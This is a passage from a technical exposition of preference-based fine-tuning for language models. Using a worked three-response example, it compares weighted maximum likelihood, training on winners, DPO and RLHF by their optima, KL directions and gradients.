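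Noise in the reward also affects the target. Suppose the score of B is 0 or 2 with equal probability instead of always 1. Its average reward is the same, but its average weight under exp(r) rises from 2.72 to (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19. Exponential weights thus favour responses with variable scores. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, warn that keeping only scores above a threshold can cause a similar bias. They avoid it by treating language generation as deterministic, and the oracle setting avoids it by assuming a fixed score for each response.

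### Training only on winners

Preference data allow an even simpler procedure, which is to discard the loser of each comparison and fine-tune on the winner. Suppose both responses come independently from π_ref. The first response, y, has a weight of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Its average weight is its average probability of winning:

W(y) = Σ π_ref(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)), summed over all opponents y′.

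By symmetry the first response wins half of all comparisons, so w̄ = 1/2. Winners in second place have the same distribution. The induced policy is therefore

π_win(y) = 2 π_ref(y) W(y).

In the running example, W equals the win rates against the reference policy found earlier (0.355, 0.569 and 0.760), so the induced policy is (0.355, 0.342, 0.304). The worst response is still the most common because it appears in many comparisons and wins some of them. The loss at β = 1 is 0.127. For this β, weighting by raw reward moves the policy too far from the reference policy, while training on winners does not move it far enough.

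Since W(y) is at most 1, training on winners can at most double a response's reference probability. The increase always falls short of doubling because a response is sometimes compared with a copy of itself and wins only half of those comparisons. In the earlier example, the tilted policy raised the probability of the rare response D from 0.1% to 89%, whereas training on winners would raise it to less than 0.2%, however high its reward.

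This limit holds even when the labels are noise-free. The winner is then the better of two samples, and C wins whenever at least one of them is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Taking the best of n samples raises the limit to n π_ref(y), because a response must be among the samples to win, and the probability of that is at most n π_ref(y).

Training on winners also has no β to adjust, although its target resembles a tilted policy when rewards differ little. For a small difference d, σ(d) is about 1/2 + d/4. If r̄ is the average reward under π_ref, then 2W(y) is about 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/2, or roughly exp((r(y) − r̄)/2), which is the tilt at β = 2. In the running example, the tilted policy at β = 2 is (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). The policy fitted to winners gives C less probability than this tilted policy does, because win probabilities level off as reward gaps grow.

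Zhang and Ranganath analyse the win rate of the same distribution. The distribution gives y probability 2 π_ref(y) W(y), so its win rate against the reference policy is the sum over y of 2 π_ref(y) W(y)², which equals 1/2 + 2 Var(W). Training on winners therefore raises the win rate most when the reference policy produces both strong and weak responses. In the running example the win rate is 55.1%, compared with 63.2% for the tilted policy. With noise-free labels and very many distinct responses, the formula gives two thirds, which agrees with the known result for the best of two samples.

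The next table compares these choices on the running example at β = 1. For the best-of-three row, we assume that the sample with the highest oracle reward is selected.

| Sampler and weight | (A, B, C) | Mean reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, exp(r)/Z | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0 |
| Reference, r | (0, 0.429, 0.571) | 1.571 | 0.209 |
| Reference, r + 1 | (0.294, 0.353, 0.353) | 1.059 | 0.070 |
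| Reference, 1 if r > 0 | (0, 0.600, 0.400) | 1.400 | 0.320 |
| Winners of reference pairs, 1 | (0.355, 0.342, 0.304) | 0.949 | 0.127 |
| Best of three reference samples, 1 | (0.125, 0.387, 0.488) | 1.363 | 0.025 |
| Uniform, exp(r) | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | 1.575 | 0.047 |

The ranking of these methods by loss depends on β. At β = 0.5, the loss from using raw-reward weights falls to 0.111, and the loss from training on winners rises to 0.382. A heuristic weight may therefore work well in one experiment only because its target happens to be close to the tilted policy for that experiment's β.

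### Published methods as samplers and weights

Most published methods repeat the fit, using the trained policy as the sampler for the next round. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The paper introduces a binary event, success, whose probability is proportional to some increasing function f(r). The first step finds the distribution of the current policy's responses given success, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to π_k(y) f(r(y)), where π_k is the policy in round k. The second step fits the next policy to this distribution by maximum likelihood. The distribution is the induced policy with sampler π_k and weight f(r).

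| Method | Sampler | Weight | Induced policy, up to a constant | Equal to π*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | current policy π_k | exp(r/β) | π_k exp(r/β) | in round one, if it starts from π_ref |
| Advantage-weighted regression | mixture μ of past policies | exp((r − V)/β) | μ exp(r/β) | only if μ = π_ref |
| STaR | greedy answers, plus answers written with a hint | 1 if correct, else 0 | correct answers among these | no |
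| ReST | current policy mixed with the original data | 1 above a threshold, else 0 | the part of the mixture above the threshold | no |
| BOLT | π_ref | exp(r/β)/Z | π_ref exp(r/β) | yes |

In reward-weighted regression, K exact rounds starting from π_ref give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(K r/β). Shu and colleagues note that this is the tilted policy at a temperature of β/K. In the running example, two rounds at β = 1 give the policy (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), which scores 0.179 below the optimum on the original objective with β = 1. Two rounds at β = 2 would give the original π*, so the target policy depends on the number of rounds as well as on β.

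In Peters and Schaal's robot task, the reward is the negative of a cost, and the weight falls exponentially as the cost rises. They aim to maximise expected reward, with no penalty for leaving a reference policy, so they can change the temperature freely during learning. In a one-dimensional example, changing the temperature this way made learning four times as fast. Under the KL-regularised objective, changing the temperature would also change the target.

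Advantage-weighted regression keeps old samples, so it moves away from the starting policy more slowly. If the second round in the running example uses equal numbers of samples from π_ref and from the first round's policy, its target is (0.088, 0.210, 0.702). The policy still drifts towards C, but less than without the old samples.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) asks a model to explain and answer reasoning problems, then trains it on the explanations that lead to correct answers. It uses greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, so the model gets one attempt per problem. If only C counted as correct in the running example and greedy decoding produced A, every weight would be zero and the prompt would drop out of the loss. Zelikman and colleagues observed this limitation in training, where the loop eventually stopped solving new problems. To address it,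 they show the model the correct answer, ask for an explanation, and train on the result as if there had been no hint. The sampler is then the model's distribution given the hint, and matching π* would require correcting for that change.

ReST samples from the current policy, adds the original training data, and trains on the responses that score above a threshold. It then raises the threshold and trains again. On German-to-English translation, Gulcehre and colleagues report an average reward of 70.9 for the supervised model. Training on all the new samples raised it to 71.9, and four rounds of filtering raised it to 77.8. A second batch of samples with three more rounds raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as the first batch. The form of the induced policy implies this increase, since a higher threshold removes lower rewards. But average reward does not measure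 J. In the running example, J is lower for a policy that always answers C than for the reference policy.

Singh and colleagues applied a variant of ReST with rewards of 0 and 1 to mathematics and programming problems. At the population level, one exact round with such rewards removes every wrong response, so filtering again changes nothing. Yet they found that several rounds worked better than one, with little improvement after the first couple. Finite sampling is one likely reason the later rounds helped, since a better policy finds correct answers to problems that produced none in the first round.

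They also compared fine-tuning the original model again in each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Both gave about the same performance on the training task, but fine-tuning the original model gave much better performance on other tasks. The induced policy does not depend on the starting model, so the population objective does not explain this difference either.

BOLT, the method of Shu and colleagues, fits the policy once, with the sampler fixed at π_ref. For each prompt, it draws several responses from π_ref, scores them, and estimates Z as the average of exp(r/β) over them. It then stores the weights and uses them in ordinary supervised training. An error in the estimate of Z changes how much the prompt counts in the fit but not the ratios between its responses' weights. With unlimited samples, the estimate is exact and the induced policy is π*.

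## The DPO objective with unlimited comparisons

Weighted maximum likelihood needs a score for every sampled response, while DPO uses only comparison outcomes. With unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss can still have the same optimum as weighted maximum likelihood, the tilted policy π*.

### From the tilted policy to a loss on pairs

Taking the logarithm of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and moving log π_ref to the left gives

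log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) = r(y)/β − log Z.

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of π*, which we write as h*(y). Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(y) = β h*(y) + β log Z.

A response's reward is therefore its implicit reward under π* plus β log Z, which is the same for every response to the prompt. In the running example at β = 1, log Z is 1.027.

| Response | π_ref | π* | h* | h* + log Z |
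|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

The last column reproduces the oracle rewards. The implicit-reward gap between C and A is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, which equals the gap between their true rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so β log Z cancels when we substitute the expression for r:

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(β h*(y1) − β h*(y2)).

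The equation no longer contains Z, but it holds for π*, which is unknown. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in its place and fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, the DPO loss is

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l)) ].

The loss on each comparison depends only on the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser under π and π_ref. It is the same loss used to fit a reward model in RLHF, with β h(y) in place of the reward model's score.

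Writing the reward as β h(y) removes only a constant per prompt, which comparisons could never determine. Any reward of this form satisfies Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = 1, because the left-hand side is the sum of the policy's probabilities. The rewards (0, 1, 2) give 2.793, but subtracting β log Z from each gives (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), which satisfies the condition and implies the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response positive probability, exactly one reward among all those that differ only by a constant per prompt has the form β h(y).

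The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(r), so Z cancels at every step. Rafailov and colleagues use this to derive a DPO loss for rankings.

### The population loss as a comparison of coin flips

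With unlimited data, we can average the loss over the random labels. Take a pair of responses y1 and y2 and define two probabilities that y1 wins:

- the oracle's preference, p = σ(r(y1) − r(y2));
- the policy's preference, q = σ(β h(y1) − β h(y2)).

As in fitting a reward model, the average loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = kl(p || q) + H(p).

Here kl(p || q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities p and q. H(p) is the entropy of the oracle's coin flip, which does not depend on the policy. Averaging over the pair distribution gives the population loss:

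L_DPO(π) = E_pairs[ kl( σ(r1 − r2) || σ(β(h1 − h2)) ) ] + constant.

Gopalan and colleagues prove this and describe it as a projection of the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that covers preference training, writes the loss for RLHF's reward model in the same form.

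In the running example, if both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, 30% of pairs are A with B, 20% are A with C and 12% are B with C. The remaining 38% pair a response with a copy of itself and contain no information. The constant is then 0.581, and the loss cannot fall below it because even the perfect policy cannot predict random labels with certainty. Training starts at π = π_ref, where every h is zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693, so reaching the optimum lowers the loss by only 0.112.

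The next table gives the preferences implied by several policies from the earlier sections, with β = 1 and pairs from the reference policy.

| Policy | B over A | C over A | C over B | DPO loss above its minimum | Loss in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.112 | 0.327 |
| Fitted to winners | 0.616 | 0.682 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| Proportional to exp(r) | 0.819 | 0.949 | 0.803 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
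| Reference without A | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | infinite | 0.320 |
| Tilted | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |

The tilted policy matches the oracle on every pair. The policy fitted to winners has preferences that are too weak, and the one proportional to exp(r) has preferences that are too strong. The reference policy without A has a slightly smaller loss in J than the reference policy itself, but its DPO loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to A beating B, which happens in 26.9% of comparisons. DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning rank the same policy first here but order the others differently.

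### The tilted policy is the only minimum

Suppose that the policy class is unrestricted, π_ref gives every response positive probability, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1. Suppose also that a chain of pairs, each with positive probability of being compared, connects any two responses to the same prompt. Then π* is the unique minimiser of the population loss. The proof has four steps.

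1. Every term kl(p || q) is zero or positive, so no policy can bring the average below zero. The tilted policy reaches zero, because β(h*(y1) − h*(y2)) = r(y1) − r(y2) for every pair.
2. Any other minimiser must also have an average of zero. Then kl(p || q) = 0 on every pair that occurs, which requires q = p. Since σ is strictly increasing, β(h(y1) − h(y2)) = r(y1) − r(y2) on each of these pairs.
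3. Adding these differences along a chain extends the equality to every pair of responses, whether or not anyone compared them. So β h(y) = r(y) + c, with the same c for all responses to the prompt.
4. This means that π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) + c)/β). The probabilities must sum to one, so exp(c/β) Z = 1 and c = −β log Z. Hence π = π*.

The proof depends on which pairs occur but not on how often they occur. If 99% of the comparisons in the running example were between A and B, 1% were between B and C, and none were between A and C, the minimiser would still be (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

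With finite data the frequencies do matter, because they affect the estimation error. The standard error of a gap fitted to n comparisons of one pair is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With 10,000 comparisons in the 99-to-1 example, the gap between A and B would have a standard error of 0.02 from 9,900 comparisons, and the gap between B and C would have a standard error of 0.23 from the other 100.

Unlike weighted maximum likelihood, DPO needs no correction when the samples come from a policy other than π_ref. At the population level, its objective can therefore have the correct optimum even without following Rafailov and colleagues' advice to sample pairs from the reference policy.

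The choice of π_ref in the loss affects the optimum because DPO tilts whatever reference policy the developer supplies. In the running example, if the developer has to fit π_ref to the preferred responses, DPO at β = 1 would converge to (0.100, 0.263, 0.636), which loses 0.032 on the original objective J. More comparisons would not reduce this shortfall.

At the optimum, the gap in implicit reward equals the gap in true reward on every pair, so comparing the two gaps also provides a check on a trained model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this to select training data in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*. They subtract the size of the model's current implicit gap from the size of the gap given by a reward model, and train on the pairs with the largest difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better when trained on 40% of the data, selected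 this way, than on the same amount selected by either gap alone.

With a learned reward model, however, a mismatch may come from an error in the reward. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. They take absolute values of both gaps so that such a pair is not mistaken for a valuable training example. They also observe that labelling with a reward model usually means always choosing the response with the higher score. These noise-free labels violate the Bradley–Terry assumption behind the proof and change the optimum.

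DPO and RLHF therefore agree only under certain conditions, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* also argues. In the oracle setting, they can disagree only if the policy class is restricted or the comparisons do not link all responses.

### Does DPO minimise forward KL?

Papers often describe DPO as minimising the forward KL, KL(π* || π), and RLHF as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π || π*). The RLHF claim follows directly from the reverse-KL value identity. Ji and colleagues prove the DPO claim for a generalised version of the loss, but it does not hold in general for the ordinary pairwise loss.

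The generalised loss uses K responses to each prompt, sampled from the reference policy. It replaces the choice between two responses by a probability for each of the K responses. The target probability of response i is a soft label computed from the rewards,

exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β),

and the policy's probability for it is

exp(h(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(h(y_j)).

The loss is the cross-entropy between these two distributions over the K samples. Ji and colleagues prove that, as K goes to infinity, its gradient becomes the gradient of KL(π* || π) for any policy, including one that cannot match π* exactly.

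The proof rests on the law of large numbers, which fixes both denominators. Since exp(h(y)) = π(y)/π_ref(y), its average under the reference policy is Σ π(y) = 1, so the sum over K samples approaches K. The average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is Z, so the other sum approaches K Z. Substituting K and K Z into the cross-entropy turns it into

−E_π_ref[ (exp(r(y)/β) / Z) · log( π(y) / (K π_ref(y)) ) ].

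K and π_ref inside the logarithm only add terms that do not depend on π. The rest is the weighted maximum likelihood loss with samples from π_ref and weights exp(r/β)/Z. This loss equals KL(π* || π) up to a constant, so with very many scored samples per prompt, generalised DPO and correctly weighted maximum likelihood are the same method.

With K = 2, the denominators vary widely between pairs of samples. In the running example at β = 1, the tilted policy has π/π_ref equal to 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. The sum of this ratio over two samples ranges from 0.72 for two As to 5.29 for two Cs, but the proof requires it to be 2. The sum also changes with π, so it cannot be treated as a constant and dropped from the loss.

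The difference can change which of two policies has the lower loss. Suppose one policy (low-C) gives C half its correct weight relative to A and B, and another (high-A) gives A twice its correct weight relative to B and C.

| | Low-C policy | High-A policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | (0.243, 0.397, 0.360) | (0.304, 0.248, 0.449) |
| Forward KL, KL(π* \|\| π) | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π \|\| π*) | 0.058 | 0.046 |
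| DPO loss above its minimum, reference pairs | 0.012 | 0.022 |

Both KL divergences are lower for the high-A policy, but the low-C policy has the lower DPO loss. The two policies make the same error on pairs of A and C. The low-C policy also errs on pairs of B and C, and the high-A policy errs by the same amount on pairs of A and B. The reference policy produces A with B 2.5 times as often as B with C, so DPO penalises the high-A policy more. If B with C were the more common pair, the high-A policy would have the lower DPO loss. Neither KL divergence between the policies depends on the pair distribution, so the ordinary DPO loss cannot be equivalent to either.

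*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) constructs a special case where the two compared responses hold all of the policy's probability, and shows that, under some further assumptions, DPO then minimises a forward KL and RLHF a reverse KL. The reason is easy to see if π_ref is uniform and β = 1. The policy's preference for y1 is then π(y1)/(π(y1) + π(y2)). The denominator is one, so this equals π(y1), and the preference probabilities for the pair are the full policy distribution. With a third response, the denominator is less than one, and the comparison depends only on how the policy divides probability between the two responses in the pair.

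Another difference is where the temperature appears. Ji and colleagues allow one temperature for the soft labels and a separate coefficient for the policy's log-ratios. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a label temperature of 1 and a coefficient of β on h. Even as K goes to infinity, the theorem gives a forward KL from the tilted policy at temperature 1 to a modified policy proportional to π^β π_ref^(1−β). This divergence is zero when π is the tilted policy at temperature β, so the optimum is still correct, but the divergence is the same as KL(π* || π) only if β = 1.

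Like all maximum likelihood methods, DPO minimises a forward KL, in this case between distributions over preference labels, with the oracle's distribution as the first argument and the policy's as the second. Gopalan and colleagues call the same quantity a reverse KL. If comparisons link all responses, the direction of the KL affects the optimum only when the model cannot represent π*. Ji and colleagues' argument about different solutions concerns this case.

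### The 2023 sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in a setting with a known reward, the score from a pretrained sentiment classifier. The task was to continue the first two to eight tokens of a film review so that the review became positive. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews to obtain the reference policy, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They compared all six pairs of continuations for each opening, 150,000 pairs in total, and always labelled the continuation with the higher classifier score as preferred.

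The researchers did 22 training runs across all methods. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, while PPO used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. PPO was run both with a reward model fitted to the preference pairs and with the classifier that defines the true reward. The other baselines were fine-tuning on the preferred responses and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. After every 100 training steps, the researchers measured each policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward.

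If both methods had reached the shared optimum, there would have been no gap. No policy can have a higher average reward than a tilted policy with the same KL divergence from π_ref. Their KL penalties would be equal, so a higher reward would mean a higher J, but the tilted policy has the highest J for its β. Changing β between runs moves the optimum along a single curve of reward against KL, which both methods share. In the running example, discarding A gives an average reward of 1.40 at a KL divergence of 0.69. The tilted policy at β = 0.625 has the same divergence and an average reward of 1.64.

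A limited model class does not explain the gap either. DPO and PPO both trained GPT-2-large, and an exact maximiser of J within that class would have the highest reward available in the class at its own KL divergence. Errors in the reward model cannot explain the gap when PPO uses the classifier directly. Apart from sampling noise in the measurements, the remaining explanation is that the PPO runs did not reach the maximum of their own objective. Default settings alone were not to blame, because Rafailov and colleagues had tuned the hyperparameters and normalised the rewards in one of their two PPO versions with the true reward. One possible cause, from their theoretical section, is that policy gradients can be noisy without a good estimate of the normaliser to subtract from the reward.

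The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task with 2023 software, but it cannot show that DPO has a better population objective. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the 2023 paper as evidence that PPO performs worse than DPO.

Later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO found the opposite. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined why PPO did poorly on academic benchmarks and identified the factors that matter most for its performance. After they accounted for these factors, PPO beat DPO and the other methods on all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to code generation. Ji and colleagues tried 15 settings of PPO when they repeated the sentiment task, and they also describe it as sensitive to its hyperparameters. The review *From RLHF to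 Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which switching from DPO to PPO improved performance by 2.5%, while better preference data improved it by 8%.

These later results do not test the shared optimum either, because when PPO uses a learned reward and finite data, its advantage may come from the reward model, the fresh responses it samples during training, or better optimisation. The reversal between 2023 and 2024 does show how much PPO's tuning can affect the ranking.

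## How the three gradients compare

KL-regularised reinforcement learning, correctly weighted maximum likelihood and DPO can all reach π*, but real training runs stop before they get there, so the intermediate policies also matter. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes this distinction for online DPO, in which the policy being trained generates the response pairs. Online DPO has the same exact solution as training with a separate reward model, but approximate implementations of the two may pass through different policies.

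The score s(y) is the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the model's parameters. A step along s(y) makes response y more likely. The scores average to zero under the policy π, E_π[s] = 0, because π(y) s(y) is the gradient of π(y) and the probabilities always sum to one.

### The three formulas

The RLHF objective is J = E_π[r − βh]. Its gradient has one part from the change in the policy's probabilities and another from the change in h, whose gradient is s:

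∇J = E_π[(r − βh) s] − β E_π[s] = E_π[(r − βh) s].

For weighted maximum likelihood with reference samples and weights exp(r/β)/Z, the ascent direction is

E_ref[(exp(r/β)/Z) s] = E_π*[s].

For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues give the direction for one labelled comparison as

β σ(βh(y_l) − βh(y_w)) (s(y_w) − s(y_l)).

The factor σ(βh(y_l) − βh(y_w)) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the opposite outcome, so surprising labels have more influence. Now average over the labels, with p and q again the oracle's and the policy's probabilities that y1 wins. The coefficient of s1 − s2 is therefore p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, and DPO's direction is

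β E_pairs[(σ(r1 − r2) − σ(β(h1 − h2))) (s1 − s2)].

| Method | Samples | Direction is zero, for an unrestricted policy, when |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | current policy, fresh after each update | r − βh is the same for every response |
| Weighted likelihood | reference policy, generated once | π = π* |
| DPO | pairs from a fixed distribution | the policy's preference equals the oracle's on every pair |

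In DPO, every token of a response has the same coefficient, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. The same is true of the other two formulas, because r and h are defined here for whole responses.

The term q lets DPO stop. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the factor σ(βh(y_l) − βh(y_w)) and found that the model could degenerate. Without this factor, the average coefficient is 2p − 1, which does not depend on the policy, so the winner's probability keeps rising relative to the loser's however far apart they already are. Noise-free labels cause a milder form of the problem, because p = 1 and q stays below 1 for any policy that gives both responses positive probability, so p − q never reaches zero.

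In the running example, let the model have one free parameter, a logit, for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. With reference-sampled pairs for DPO, the three directions for the logit of y are:

- RLHF: π(y) times the amount by which r(y) − βh(y) exceeds its average under π;
- weighted likelihood: π*(y) − π(y);
- DPO: 2β π_ref(y) times the average of p − q over opponents from π_ref.

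The factor π(y) makes RLHF slow to bring back a response that has become rare. If the policy has collapsed to (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), the RLHF direction at β = 1 raises the logit of A by only 0.006 per unit of step size, while weighted likelihood raises it by 0.178. Sampled data makes the RLHF problem worse, because most batches would contain no A.

### The first step from the reference policy

Training usually starts at π = π_ref, where h = 0 and q = 1/2 on every pair. Suppose DPO's pairs come from the reference policy, and let W(y) again be the average probability that y beats a reference response. The two halves of s1 − s2 contribute equally, so DPO's direction becomes 2β E_ref[(W − 1/2) s]. Since E_ref[s] = 0 at this point, all three directions are covariances with the score:

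- RLHF: Cov_ref(r, s);
- weighted likelihood: Cov_ref(exp(r/β)/Z, s);
- DPO: 2β Cov_ref(W, s).

For a logit, the covariance is the reference probability times the response's excess over the average. For example, the RLHF entry for A is 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.350. At β = 1, the directions are as follows.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | −0.350 | 0.090 | 0.260 |
| Weighted likelihood | −0.321 | −0.008 | 0.329 |
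| DPO | −0.145 | 0.042 | 0.104 |

DPO's step is less than half as long as RLHF's but points almost the same way, with an angle of about 2 degrees between them. The angle between RLHF and weighted likelihood is about 16 degrees.

RLHF and DPO raise the logit of B, while weighted likelihood lowers it, because each method compares B with a different average. For RLHF, B's reward of 1 is above the mean reward of 0.7. For DPO, its average win probability of 0.569 is above one half. For weighted likelihood, its exponential weight of 2.72 is below the average weight, Z = 2.79, which is high because C has a weight of 7.39. RLHF raises a response's logit if its reward is above 0.70, DPO if it is above about 0.68, and weighted likelihood if it is above log Z = 1.03.

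A small step of weighted likelihood lowers B's logit but slightly raises its probability, because A's logit falls much more. All three methods eventually lower B's probability from 0.300 to 0.292, its value under π*.

The temperature β affects the first gradient step differently in each method. It has no effect on RLHF's first step, because the KL penalty has zero gradient at π_ref. In weighted likelihood, it changes the step's direction through the weights exp(r/β). In DPO, it changes only the step's length, as a factor multiplying the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds the same factor in the gradients of most DPO variants, so a small β also shrinks the updates.

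### DPO's first step is a step on the winners

At the first step, if the pairs are sampled from the reference model, DPO's population gradient is β times the gradient of fine-tuning on winners alone. This holds even though DPO is often described as raising the probability of winners and lowering that of losers.

When q = 1/2, DPO's direction is (β/2)(E[s(y_w)] − E[s(y_l)]). Every pair contains one winner and one loser, and both responses came from π_ref, so E[s(y_w)] + E[s(y_l)] = 2 E_ref[s] = 0. Lowering the losers therefore has the same average effect as raising the winners, and the direction reduces to β E[s(y_w)], which is β times the maximum likelihood step on winners. This agrees with the logit calculation, where the winner-only distribution (0.355, 0.342, 0.304) minus the reference policy is (−0.145, 0.042, 0.104), up to rounding.

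The DPO and winner-only gradients stop matching once the policy moves. Training on winners stops at the winner-only distribution, where DPO at β = 1 still has a direction of (−0.074, 0.015, 0.059), about half as long as at the start. The match can also fail at the first step if the pairs come from another model, since the scores of winners and losers then need not cancel. A short DPO run with a small learning rate on pairs from the reference model should look much like supervised training on the winners. Later in training, the losers keep DPO moving towards π*.

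### Small reward gaps

If rewards differ little compared with β, then exp(r/β)/Z is about 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward under π_ref. If they also differ little compared with the label temperature τ, the earlier approximation for winners gives W ≈ 1/2 + (r − r̄)/(4τ). Substituting these into the covariances gives

| Method | First step when gaps are small |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Cov_ref(r, s) |
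| Weighted likelihood | (1/β) Cov_ref(r, s) |
| DPO | (β/2τ) Cov_ref(r, s) |

All three gradients then point in the same direction and differ only in length. Dividing the rewards in the running example by ten shows this. At β = τ = 1, RLHF gives (−0.0350, 0.0090, 0.0260), weighted likelihood gives (−0.0352, 0.0082, 0.0271), and twice the DPO step is (−0.0349, 0.0090, 0.0259).

The rewards have to be small relative to both temperatures. If β also falls to 0.1, the weighted likelihood gradient returns to its original direction, (−0.321, −0.008, 0.329), because its weights depend only on r/β. The DPO gradient stays aligned with the RLHF gradient because its direction at π_ref depends on r/τ.

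### A squared loss with RLHF's gradient

There is a pairwise loss whose gradient matches RLHF's throughout training, whatever the size of the reward gaps. It fits the implicit reward gap to the true one by least squares:

L_sq(π) = E_pairs[((r1 − r2) − β(h1 − h2))²].

Let f = r − βh, so that the loss is the average of (f1 − f2)². The gradient of f is −βs. If we treat the pairs as fixed data while differentiating, the descent direction is 2β E[(f1 − f2)(s1 − s2)]. Now let both responses come independently from the current policy. Multiplying out gives two terms of the form E_π[f s] and two of the form E_π[f] E_π[s], which are zero. Hence

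−∇L_sq = 4β E_π[f s] = 4β ∇J.

Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved the general result behind this in *VarGrad* for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to an intractable one. They showed that half the variance of log(π/π*) has the same gradient as the reverse KL, provided one sets the sampling distribution equal to π only after differentiating. The squared loss is such a variance, because f = β log(π*/π) + β log Z and half the mean squared difference of two independent draws is their variance.

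The order of operations matters because, if the gradient also runs through the sampling distribution, the policy can reduce the loss by putting less probability on responses with large errors. At π_ref with β = 1, the descent direction divided by 4 would be (−0.320, 0.168, 0.152) instead of (−0.350, 0.090, 0.260), so B would gain more than C.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the special case of equal rewards to compare DPO's regularisation with the KL penalty. Its equation omits a factor of 2, which does not affect the gradient's direction. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives a single-sample version, in which differentiating half the squared log-ratio on the policy's own samples yields an unbiased gradient of the KL penalty, although the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the penalty itself. Differentiating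 the average log-ratio on fixed samples instead gives E_π[s], which is zero, so the penalty would contribute nothing to the expected gradient.

The agreement also holds sample by sample with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a standard reinforcement learning estimator. RLOO scores each response by its reward minus the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. With two samples and the KL penalty included in the reward, its gradient estimate is exactly proportional to the gradient of the squared loss on that pair. The second response thus serves as a baseline, which can reduce noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average direction. Richter and colleagues derive the same estimator for any number of samples.

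*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) turned the squared loss into a training method. Each round samples pairs of responses, usually with at least one from the current policy π_t, and fits the difference in log π − log π_t within each pair to the reward difference times a step size η. An exact fit gives a new policy proportional to π_t exp(ηr), an update known as mirror descent. If training starts from π_ref with η = 1/β, one exact round reaches π*. Further rounds would move past it, as in reward-weighted regression, because the loss penalises distance from π_t instead of π_ref.

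Gao and colleagues also prove that a single Gauss–Newton step on the loss is a natural policy gradient step. The Gauss–Newton step linearises the model and solves the resulting least-squares problem. The natural policy gradient is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter change affects the policy. In the running example with η = 1, the Gauss–Newton step changes the logits by (−1, 0, 1) and reaches π*, while a plain gradient step of the same size does not. The squared loss can therefore produce quite different updates depending on how far each round's optimisation goes.

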